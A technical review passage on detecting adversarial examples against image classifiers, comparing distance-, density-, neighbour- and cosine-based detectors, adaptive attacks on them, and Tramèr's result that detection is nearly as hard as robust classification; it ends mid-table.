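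Lee and colleagues' score uses the closest class mean, even if it is not the mean of the predicted class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version with no class information, which detected the same four attacks about as well. Detecting these attacks therefore did not require a mismatch between the predicted label and the embedding, because the embeddings were unusual for any class.

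### Nearest neighbours and local intrinsic dimensionality

Nearest-neighbour detectors compare the input with the training images instead of with a distribution fitted to them. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the k training images closest to the input at each layer and counts how many in total have a label that differs from the prediction. This count is called the nonconformity, and the credibility of the prediction is the share of held-out clean images with a nonconformity at least as high. With four layers and 75 neighbours at each, an input has 300 neighbours. If 60 of them have a different label from the prediction, and 3% of held-out images have a nonconformity of 60 or more, the credibility is 0.03.

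The count changes in jumps, so an attacker cannot follow its gradient directly. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) found that the adaptive attacks they tried often had to change what the image showed. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) got around the jumps with an approximation that gradient descent could use. Its attack cut the method's accuracy on MNIST to 17.44% with an L∞ budget of 0.2, or 51/255, and was much more effective than Papernot and McDaniel's attack.

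Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, also uses neighbours but looks at how their distances are spread. In a space of m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2ᵐ, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance gives an estimate of m. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that a clean image has neighbours from one class's low-dimensional region. An attacked image sits between several such regions, so its neighbours together span more dimensions. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

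LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]

If an image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing each distance by the largest and averaging the logarithms gives −0.59. The LID is the negative reciprocal of this average, 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.12 and the LID is 8.5. Ma and colleagues constructed a case in which a normal point and an adversarial one had the same kernel density and the same mean distance to their neighbours, but LIDs of about 1.5 and 4.4 respectively.

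Their detector estimates the LID at every layer, using a random batch of 100 clean images, and feeds the estimates to a logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 0.82 against the one-step attack and 0.99 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 0.91 for kernel density against the latter.

Ma and colleagues then added the LID to the attack's objective. The attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images, and they concluded that knowing about the detector did not help the attacker. The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because suitable images existed and the search didn't find them. The objective penalised large changes but did not cap them, so the attack could have produced an ordinary clean photograph of another class, which would have had the wrong label and usually a normal LID. In the setting where the attack failed 100% of the time on all three datasets,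 it also lowered the LID at only one layer, while the detector used every layer.

An attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at detecting adversarial examples that came from a different network.

### The survey of ten detectors

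By the time the Mahalanobis and LID detectors appeared, there was already good reason to distrust tests with unadapted attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- With zero knowledge, the attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
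- With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the detector's parameters and can optimise against it.
- With limited knowledge, the attacker knows how the detector works and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against the first attacker than their inventors believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. An attacker with perfect knowledge got past all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

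Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, kernel density was the most effective on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10. When they compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its closest adversarial example, the adversarial one had the higher density 80% of the time. But Feinman and colleagues had found that 92.4% of the CIFAR-10 examples they made with Carlini and Wagner's attack had a lower density than the originals. The two studies used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and their changes had an average L2 size of 2.70. The L2 version needed only about 0.17 on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network. Changes as large as those in the L0 attack may well move an image off the data manifold even if smaller ones don't.

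On MNIST the detector did catch ordinary attacks, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density:

max(−log density(x′) − m, 0)

Here m is the median of −log density on the training images, so the penalty disappears once the density at the attacked image is at least that of a typical training image. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusts it until the penalty is zero. This worked, but the mean L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. The limited-knowledge attack did equally well when it estimated the density from 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%.

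Another of the ten detectors shows one way that results on MNIST can be misleading. It looked for unusual weight on the directions in which clean images vary least, and it worked on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced the signal to pixels at the edge of the picture, which are almost always black in real digits and slightly grey after an attack. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector failed on them. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade it by not changing the image along those directions.

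The survey's results also depended heavily on the attack's objective. Feinman and colleagues' other score measures how much the network's output varies under dropout, when units are randomly switched off. It still detected 60% of adversarial examples from the first attack tailored to it, but an attack with a better objective fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes on CIFAR-10 were about five times as large as without the defence, though still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

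### Can training make density more informative?

In 2018, Pang, Du and colleagues kept the kernel-density detector but changed how the network learns its embeddings (*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*). They wanted the clean embeddings of each class to lie close to a small set, so that the detector could accept only a small region.

Their method, reverse cross-entropy, trains the network to be wrong in a uniform way. For an image of class y, the target gives class y a probability of 0 and each of the other C − 1 classes 1/(C − 1). The loss is

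−(1/(C − 1)) Σ log pₖ, summed over all k ≠ y

After training, the true class gets the lowest probability. The finished classifier then flips the sign of every logit, which gives the true class the highest probability.

Flipping the signs of the logits replaces each probability with its reciprocal and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reversed network gives three classes probabilities of 0.01, 0.52 and 0.47, where the first is the true class. The reciprocals are 100, 1.92 and 2.13, so the final probabilities are 0.961, 0.018 and 0.020. The gap between the two wrong classes shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.002. Pang and colleagues prove that, in general, the differences between wrong classes shrink in proportion to α² as the training error α goes to zero. With ordinary cross-entropy or label smoothing, they shrink only in proportion to α.

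This near-equality limits where the embeddings can lie. If all the wrong classes have to stay equally likely, an attacker can't just push an image over the nearest boundary, because that makes one wrong class more likely than the rest. Moving the embedding while keeping the wrong classes equal leads to a point where all C classes are equally likely, so the confidence is only 1/C.

The change did not reduce clean accuracy. A 32-layer ResNet had an error rate of 7.02% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.13% under cross-entropy. Against attacks not designed to evade the detector, density usually separated the images better. Its AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92 for high-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples and from 0.84 to 0.94 for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class. For the one-step attack, it fell slightly, from 0.997 to 0.980.

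Pang and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's tailored density attack:

| Dataset and training loss | Mean size of the change (root mean square, 0–255 scale) | Attacked images below the median training density |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 17.12 | 1% |
| MNIST, reverse cross-entropy | 31.59 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy | 3.89 | 12% |

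The attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about three times as much, and Pang and colleagues describe the resulting images as visibly noisy. The mean L2 size of the change rose from about 0.27 to 0.85 in the usual units. An L2 size of 0.85 is above the common budget of 0.5 but only about half the 1.74 that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

The last column is not a detection rate, because half of all clean training images are also below the median density. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would need a much lower threshold and would accept many of these attacked images. On CIFAR-10, 88% of the attacked images had at least the median density. Reverse cross-entropy seems to have made attacks harder, which supports changing the embeddings rather than only measuring them, but the tailored attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset.

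### What happens when the attack targets the score?

Two 2026 studies by the same researchers attacked distance-based detectors using the detectors' own scores. The first, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), used CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. With CLIP's weights fixed, the study compared all four kinds of detector on its image embeddings.

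They also proposed their own detector, which compares each image with 70 general text prompts about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities, and how stable they are under slight blurs and shifts, in 43 numbers. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image as clean or attacked. Against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 92.9% of attacked images with a false-positive rate of 5%.

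For the comparison, Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated new adversarial examples against each detector, using PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack that warps the image. PGD ran for 20 steps with an L∞ budget of 0.04 (about 10/255) on CIFAR-10, and for 10 steps with a budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255) on STL-10. The table gives AUROCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, mean of three attacks | STL-10, PGD | STL-10, mean of three attacks |
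|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.735 | 0.692 | 0.776 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.693 | 0.768 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.728 | 0.689 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.684 | 0.656 | 0.670 | 0.648 |
| Response profile | 0.824 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.838 |

Under these attacks, the large differences that earlier papers reported between distance, density and neighbour scores mostly disappear, and LID comes last. The results probably overstate how well all five detectors work, because 10 or 20 steps are few for an attack that has to fool a classifier and a detector at once. The study also does not specify how the attack's objective balanced those two goals. It gives no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate for this comparison, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.74 could still catch very few adversarial examples at a 5% false-positive rate.

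The second study, *Learning to Verify*, is a much harder test, in which softmax confidence caught at most 2.3% of attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran PGD for 80 steps at 8/255 and kept only attacks that succeeded within the budget. They also tested a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between embedding entries. With about 5% of clean images rejected, it caught none of the attacks on CIFAR-10, 1.4% on SVHN and 0.2% on STL-10. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.006, so the attacked image scored as more typical than the clean one in more than 99% of random pairs.

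This contradicts the premise, at least for an ordinary ResNet-18. An attacked image can have the wrong label and sit closer to the training embeddings than almost any real image does. Lee and colleagues' complete detector, which uses full covariance and several layers, would make the attacker satisfy more constraints and might do somewhat better. But a logistic regression trained on the network's internal activations also detected 0% of attacked images on all three datasets, so access to more internal information was not enough.

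The study's trained verifier caught 39% to 47% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. At a stricter rate of 1%, it still caught 22% on CIFAR-10, 25% on SVHN and 29% on STL-10. These figures look fairly trustworthy for the 8/255 budget, because two other attack procedures not used in the verifier's training gave nearly the same results, though more random restarts could lower the figures.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used embedding distance to train the verifier. For each class, they selected up to 256 internal activations that best separated genuine members of the class from adversarial images targeting it. The typical values of these activations formed the class's signature. The attacks used in training had to fool both the classifier and the verifier while resembling the target class's signature, which was meant to produce harder training examples.

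Leaving out the signatures improved detection. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 57% to 51%. However, the signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

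## Does cosine similarity detect adversarial examples better than softmax confidence?

Cosine-based detectors have usually matched or beaten softmax confidence when the attacker ignored the detector. But few researchers compared the two directly, and even fewer let the attacker optimise against a cosine score. Most of these detectors also use other components, such as extra trained layers or a second network, so it is hard to tell how much the cosine contributes.

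### What does a cosine score measure?

The simplest cosine detector compares the embedding z with the prototype of each class and rejects the image if even the best match is poor:

reject if maxₖ cos(z, prototypeₖ) < t

The highest cosine similarity measures how well the embedding matches a class, whereas softmax confidence depends only on how far that class is ahead of the others. Suppose a cosine classifier with three classes and a scale of 10 gives one image cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, and another image cosines of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.2. The top class leads by 0.5 in both cases, so the images get the same softmax confidence of 0.987. A cosine threshold of 0.5 rejects only the second image, because its embedding is 73 degrees from its nearest prototype.

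The extra information in cosine similarity helps only if attacked images match every class poorly. An attack that moves the embedding close to the wrong class's prototype evades detection, and an attacker can optimise for this directly because cosine similarity has a gradient, as logits do.

Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the embedding, which can itself be informative. The altered fox photographs with logits in the thousands must have had very long embeddings, but a cosine score would not reflect that. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, found that their network's output vectors were much shorter for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though they had trained it with a loss that ignores length.

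Softmax confidence is also easy to beat in the most common test. Against ordinary PGD, Kalita and Singh measured an AUROC of 0.37 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255, all worse than random guessing (0.5). The AUROC falls because a larger budget lets the attack raise the model's confidence in the wrong class. Rejecting the most confident images instead of the least confident would have given 0.977 at 8/255, but that rule would miss attacks that stop at the decision boundary. Beating softmax confidence against PGD at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence for any detector.

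### Word vectors against a softmax ensemble

Shalev and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, although neither of their tests put a threshold on a cosine. They gave a network five output heads and trained each to predict a word vector for the class name. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from text, arranged so that words with related meanings point in similar directions. Each head used a different set of word vectors, so every class had five different targets. Training minimised the sum of the cosine distances,

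loss = Σₖ ½ (1 − cos(fₖ(x), eₖ(y)))

where fₖ(x) is the output of head k and eₖ(y) is its word vector for the correct class y. The finished network picks the class with the smallest total distance.

The comparison model was an ensemble of five softmax classifiers with different random starting weights. Both models learned the 645 ImageNet classes that had ready-made word vectors. The adversarial images were made with a single gradient step of 0.007 (about 1.8/255) on a third network, then used against both models. The attacker therefore had no access to the classifiers or the detectors.

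One detector rejected an image unless all five predictors named the same class. The other used a score. For the word-vector model, this was the total squared length of the outputs, and for the ensemble it was based on softmax.

| Test | Word-vector model | Softmax ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught by the disagreement rule | 62.04% | 43.88% |
| Clean images rejected by that rule | 15.16% | 11.69% |
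| Attacks caught by disagreement, with 3% of clean images rejected | 28.64% | 15.41% |
| Attacks caught by the score, with 5% of clean images rejected | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| AUROC of the score | 0.896 | 0.887 |

The first two rows don't give a clear ranking, because a stricter detector catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. If the ensemble had rejected extra images at random until its false rejection rate reached 15.16%, it would have caught about 46% of attacks, and a sensible threshold would do better. Between 3% and 11.69% false rejection, the ensemble gained about 3.3 points of detection for each extra point of false rejection. If that rate did not improve beyond 11.69%, the ensemble would catch at most 55% of attacks at 15.16%. The word-vector model therefore probably had the better disagreement test, and the comparison at 3% supports this.

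The last two rows compare cosine with softmax confidence more directly, and they show almost no difference. The ensemble's softmax score caught 42.7% of attacks while rejecting 5% of clean images. Its disagreement rule caught about the same share of attacks but rejected more than twice as many clean images. The gap between 62% and 44% therefore arises because the disagreement rule used the softmax ensemble poorly.

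Even the advantage in disagreement may come mostly from the different training targets rather than the cosine. Shalev and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer easily between softmax classifiers, and that using different training targets reduces this transfer. They did not test five cosine heads with identical targets, which would have separated the effect of the cosine from the effect of varying the targets.

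### Cosine heads on the inner layers

Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, reported a much larger gap. Their detector, U-CAN, leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and attaches a small head to each of several layers. Each head compresses its layer's features into a short vector, scales it to length 1 and compares it with one learned vector per class. The heads train only on clean images, with ArcFace's angular margin. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that this produces tight, widely separated class clusters, so an image that crosses from one class to another is easier to detect.

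U-CAN passes the output of its cosine heads to an existing detector, such as deep k-nearest neighbours or deep neural rejection, and that detector makes the final decision. Deep neural rejection trains support vector machines (classifiers that separate classes by a wide margin) on several layers and rejects an input when their combined evidence fits no class.

The tests covered CIFAR-10, a set of 45 kinds of mammal and six ImageNet classes, with three network designs. The attacks were PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of rejected inputs that are attacked) with recall (the share of attacked inputs that the detector rejects):

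F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

U-CAN had an average F1 of 90.1%, compared with 48.4% for softmax confidence, though the two were about level on the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. At least some of the softmax thresholds must have been badly placed for these attacks, which explains part of the gap on the other networks. If half the inputs are attacked, a detector that rejects everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7%, higher than the softmax average.

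An earlier version of the paper shows more clearly what the heads contributed, because it ran the same detectors with and without them. These are average F1 scores over nine combinations of dataset and network, at 8/255:

| Detector | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, original features | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine heads | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
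| Neural rejection, original features | 78.3 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Neural rejection, cosine heads | 95.1 | 88.3 | 85.8 |

The heads improved neural rejection in some combinations and worsened it in others, which the average does not show. On the original features, its F1 was close to 66.7% for every vision transformer, no better than rejecting everything, and the heads raised it to more than 92%. In three of the nine combinations, neural rejection did better without the heads against all three attacks. With ResNet-50 on the ImageNet classes, for instance, the heads lowered its F1 against AutoAttack from 99.4% to 92.6%.

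These scores are also best cases, because the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each attack, network and dataset. A defender could do this only with examples of the attack. The heads had extra training on class labels, so the comparison does not show that heads trained with an ordinary softmax loss would have done worse.

### Similarity to class centres, layer by layer

A 2025 detector does without extra training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, averaged the features of each class's training images at every block of a trained network and scaled each average to length 1. Every class then has a path of centres through the network. The detector takes the cosine between a new image's features and each centre, and adds them up with a weight ωₗ for each layer l:

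S(class) = Σₗ ωₗ cos(featuresₗ, centreₗ)

The detector rejects an image if its highest S, the weighted average of its cosines with a class across the blocks, is below a threshold. A clean image should stay near one class's path, while an attacked image should start near its true class and end near the wrong one. Suppose an attacked image has cosines of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with its true class over four blocks, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with the wrong class. With equal weights, the averages are 0.45 and 0.55. A clean image with cosines of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 averages 0.75, so the threshold that Sun and colleagues used, 0.6855, would reject the attacked image and accept the clean one.

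In this example, the attacked image matches its wrong class in the last block as well as the clean image matches its correct class. Sun and colleagues left out the final layers for much the same reason, since features there cluster tightly around the class centres. A plain cosine score on the final embedding would therefore have missed most of the signal they found.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 80.28% of attacked images with a ResNet-20 and 82.8% with a ResNet-18. The attack was an automatic version of PGD that ran for 20 steps at 8/255. Choosing the detector's threshold required attacked images, because it was set to separate them from clean images as well as possible. The paper gives no softmax baseline.

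Sun and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate either, but another of their experiments puts a lower limit on it. They relabelled every rejected image by a vote among the middle layers and kept the network's label for accepted images. Clean accuracy fell from 92.03% to 82.77% on the ResNet-20 and from 92.24% to 80.01% on the ResNet-18. A clean image can lose its correct label only if the detector rejects it, so the detector must have rejected at least 9.3% of clean images on the ResNet-20 and 12.2% on the ResNet-18.

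The vote raised accuracy on attacked images from about 5% to 44% and 46%, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that ordinary networks have some inherent robustness. But the attack targeted only the network's final output. An attacker who knew about the vote would target the middle layers as well, so these results can't be compared with the 51% to 53% measured for adversarially trained networks.

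### Neighbours and gradients

Neighbour statistics can also use the cosine. Local intrinsic dimensionality normally uses Euclidean distances to the nearest images of any class, but a cosine version uses only training images of the predicted class and replaces each distance with 1 − cos. If the four nearest images have cosines of 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90 with the input, the distances are 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and the estimate is 2.8. If the cosines are 0.72, 0.715, 0.705 and 0.70, the distances are almost equal and the estimate is 29. Restricting the neighbours to one class makes the score depend on the predicted label, so an image that only resembles another class's training images no longer looks normal.

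Other detectors compare gradients. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) computes the gradient at the input and finds its highest cosine similarity with the gradients at a fixed set of training images. This maximum was usually lower for attacked images than for the originals, and the detector had a near-perfect AUROC even when the test mixed several attacks. Gradient length also separated clean from attacked images, so using the cosine alone would again discard useful information. In these tests, the attackers had only partial knowledge of the system.

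*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) takes the direction in which an attack would push the image next and measures the angle between it and the directions for a class prototype. These directions depend strongly on the image's original class, so they can still reveal that an image shows a dog after an attack has made the network classify it as a cat. The method is meant for defenders who have only a few reference images per class, too few to estimate a density.

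### KoALA's disagreement test

*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) directly tested whether cosine similarity improves a detector, and on CIFAR-10 it mostly made the detector worse. The method replaces the final layer with class prototypes, finds the nearest one in two ways, and accepts the image only if both give the same class.

The method first rescales the embedding p and each prototype c so that each vector's entries are positive and add up to 1. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ cᵢ log(cᵢ/pᵢ), which responds to many small changes. The other, which Li and Shoukry call L0, counts the entries where c and p differ by more than τ = 0.75 times their average difference.

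Suppose class A has the prototype (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and class B has (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20). The embedding (0.28, 0.28, 0.22, 0.22) has a divergence of 0.007 from A and 0.037 from B, so divergence favours A. The second measure counts the entries that differ from the prototype by more than 0.75 times the average difference, and it favours the class with the lower count. All four entries differ from A by 0.03, which is also the average difference, so the count for A is 4. The count for B is 2, so this measure favours B. The detector rejects the image because the two measures disagree.

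The example also shows why the encoder needs fine-tuning. The embedding is very close to A, but its small differences from A are evenly spread, so they all count. Without fine-tuning, KoALA gave the right answer on only 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Li and Shoukry prove that an attack cannot make both measures favour the wrong class if the two prototypes differ enough in at least one entry and the attack moves the embedding only slightly. However, a small change to the pixels can move an ordinary network's embedding a long way. At 2/255, 3,345 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images met the theorem's conditions, and PGD succeeded on none of them. With CLIP, only 510 of 5,000 test images from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, met the conditions.

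To see which measures work best, the researchers fine-tuned a separate ResNet-18 for each combination. These are the CIFAR-10 results for PGD at 2/255:

| Measures that have to agree | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence and L0 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Divergence and cosine | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| L0 and cosine | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| KoALA⁺ (described below) | 0.96 | 0.97 |

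On a fixed network, requiring a third measure to agree can only add rejections, so the drop from 0.81 to 0.55 must come from the fine-tuning, which changed the embeddings. Li and Shoukry think aligning the angles conflicts with aligning the individual entries.

With CLIP, adding cosine similarity raised recall from 0.85 to 0.94. Li and Shoukry attribute this to all three measures giving nearly random results on attacked images, so that they rarely agreed. The detector also flagged about 44% of clean images as adversarial.

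KoALA⁺ instead attaches a short code to each prototype (for CIFAR-10, ten entries with a single 1) and trains a small extra head with a cosine loss to reproduce that code. The head in effect acts as a second classifier whose output counts toward the decision. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the cosine loss can't change the original embedding.

Recall in the table counts attacked images that KoALA either rejects or accepts and labels correctly, so it is not a detection rate. Li and Shoukry separately measured the share of attacked images that the detector rejected, counting only images it had handled correctly before the attack. KoALA⁺ rejected 71% of these under PGD, compared with 64% for the version that uses only the divergence and L0.

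The attacks also appear to have been weak. The undefended ResNet-18 kept 32% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, where such networks normally keep almost none. Some of the fine-tuned networks did better under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The study has no softmax-confidence baseline.

### CLIP and text prompts

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, proposed a detector that never consults the classifier under attack. It uses CLIP to compare the image with ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels":

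1. Compute the ten cosines for each of 200 clean images, and record their means and standard deviations.
2. Standardise the cosines and find the direction in which they vary most (the first principal component).
3. For a new image, standardise its ten cosines in the same way and project them onto that direction. The result is the detection score.

The researchers tested the method on Tiny-ImageNet and on a set of street-surface photographs published after CLIP, so CLIP could not have seen them in training. PGD, AutoAttack and three other attacks had a budget of 8/255, while DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack were designed to find small L2 changes. The table gives AUROCs for two of the four classifiers. The wavelet method is a classical way to estimate image noise without a neural network.

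| Classifier and detector | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CLIP prompts | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| Wide ResNet, wavelet noise | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP prompts | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.628 | 0.635 |
| ConvNeXt, wavelet noise | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.504 | 0.502 |

The detector seems to respond largely to noise, visible or not. A simple wavelet-based noise estimate works almost as well against PGD and AutoAttack, and both methods do much worse against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes made by those two attacks follow edges within the image and look less like random noise. CLIP does add something, since the wavelet method does no better than chance against these two attacks.

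"An image with noise" separated clean from attacked images well for most attacks, but the similar phrase "A noisy image" was almost useless. The researchers chose phrases by how well they worked on a validation set, so the method depends partly on known attacks, although it needs no attacked images once the phrases are fixed. They did not compare it with softmax confidence.

### What happens when the attacker knows?

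Every result so far comes from attacks that did not optimise against the detector. An attacker who does can adapt the logit-matching trick to make the adversarial image's embedding match that of a clean image from another class, so its cosines with the prototypes match too. Detectors that use several layers force the attacker to match more features at once, which is harder but not obviously impossible.

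The attacker's task is different with the CLIP detector. The attacker only has to keep a single number, the detector's final score, normal while fooling a separate classifier. CLIP's weights are public, so the attacker can compute the gradient of that score. Krakover and colleagues did not test this attack. The closest test is on the response-profile detector, which also relies on CLIP's similarity to text prompts and did clearly worse when attacked with PGD directly.

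Mizrahi and colleagues attacked their own detector, U-CAN, with full knowledge of both the classifier and the cosine heads. Its F1 fell to 70.0%, not far above the 66.7% for rejecting everything. That score doesn't show whether U-CAN is still useful under attack. It could mean catching 55% of attacks while rejecting only 2% of clean images, which would be useful, or catching 95% while rejecting too many clean images (76%) to be useful. They also ran adaptive attacks against four rival detectors, but not against softmax confidence, so U-CAN's large lead over softmax confidence was measured only on attacks that ignore both detectors.

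A detector that does well against attackers unaware of it can do worse than chance against attackers who target it. Kalita and Singh's consistency score, which does not use the cosine, had an AUROC of 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255 against ordinary PGD, far ahead of softmax confidence. When the attack also optimised for consistency, the AUROC fell to 0.09 and 0.05, because the attacked images became more stable than the clean ones. Softmax confidence also failed when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked it directly. To show that a cosine score is the better detector, researchers would have to attack it through its own gradient too, on the same network and at the same false-positive rate as softmax confidence.

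## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying the input correctly?

Detecting an attack isn't much easier than classifying the input correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out what an altered image really shows. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, the option to reject inputs can at most double the distance at which a defence works. Detection can't be harder at the same perturbation budget, because any robust classifier is also a robust detector that never rejects anything.

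### Scoring a classifier that may reject

Tramèr counts a test image as a success only if the system accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The share of images that pass is the robust accuracy with rejection, which is zero for a system that rejects everything. Most detector papers instead report detection rates or AUROCs, which can be high even when the system accepts many misclassified images.

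Take 1,000 clean test images and one attacked version of each:

| | Rejected | Accepted with the right label | Accepted with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Attacked images | 800 | 10 | 190 |

The detector catches 80% of the attacked images and rejects 5% of the clean ones. However, the attack raises the number of accepted mistakes from 50 to 190, and 95% of the labels the system gives to attacked images are wrong. If 170 of the 190 mistakes involve images that the system handled correctly before the attack, then 730 images meet both requirements, and the robust accuracy with rejection is 73%.

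An AUROC can mislead even more. Suppose every attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than 900 of 1,000 clean images and a lower score than the other 100. A random attacked image then outranks a random clean one 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a threshold that rejects only 50 clean images must be above the score of every attacked image, so the detector catches no attacks. Real detectors can come close to this. On SVHN, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's trained verifier had an AUROC of 0.72 against an L2 attack, but 94.5% of the attacks got through.

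Robust accuracy with rejection also allows a direct comparison between detectors and classifiers. On CIFAR-10, nearly every attack at 8/255 fooled the classifier, and the verifier accepted 57% of those that did. The verifier's robust accuracy with rejection therefore can't be much above 43%. The adversarially trained networks on RobustBench average 53% at the same perturbation size without rejecting anything, although adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

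### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that is robust at 4/255:

1. Run the detector on the submitted image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within 4/255 of that image for a version that the detector accepts, and return the label of that version.
3. If there is no such version, guess.

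This works for any clean image x on which the detector is robust and any attacked version x′ within 4/255 of it. If the detector accepts x′, its label must be right, because x′ is within 8/255 of x. If the detector rejects x′, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within 4/255 of x′. Any accepted image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x, so its label must also be right.

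The new classifier is therefore correct at 4/255 on every image for which the detector was robust at 8/255. The same argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. A version of it applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at 4/255 can be turned into a detector robust at 8/255. The detector rejects an image whenever another image within 4/255 of it gets a different label. If an attacker found an accepted image with the wrong label within 8/255 of x, the image halfway between it and x would be within 4/255 of both. That halfway image would have the same wrong label, because otherwise the detector would have rejected the attacked image, so the classifier would not be robust at x. The detector also rejects clean images close to a decision boundary,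 which can lower its clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy.

The two results can be used to check new claims about detectors. The best classifier on RobustBench has a measured robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, which corresponds to a slow detector whose robust accuracy with rejection is also 75.28% at 16/255. Anyone who reports a much higher figure for a detector at 16/255 is also implicitly claiming a record for classification at 8/255.

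### What published detectors imply

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's clean error from 100%. In the example above, this gives 100 − 5 − 20 − 5 = 70%. The true figure is higher, at 73%, because the subtraction counts some images twice and treats every accepted attack as a failure, including the 10 that the classifier labels correctly. He then compared the result with the accuracy of the best classifier he knew of at half the budget.

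For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. These are the figures for some detectors from earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget, when Tramèr compared them |
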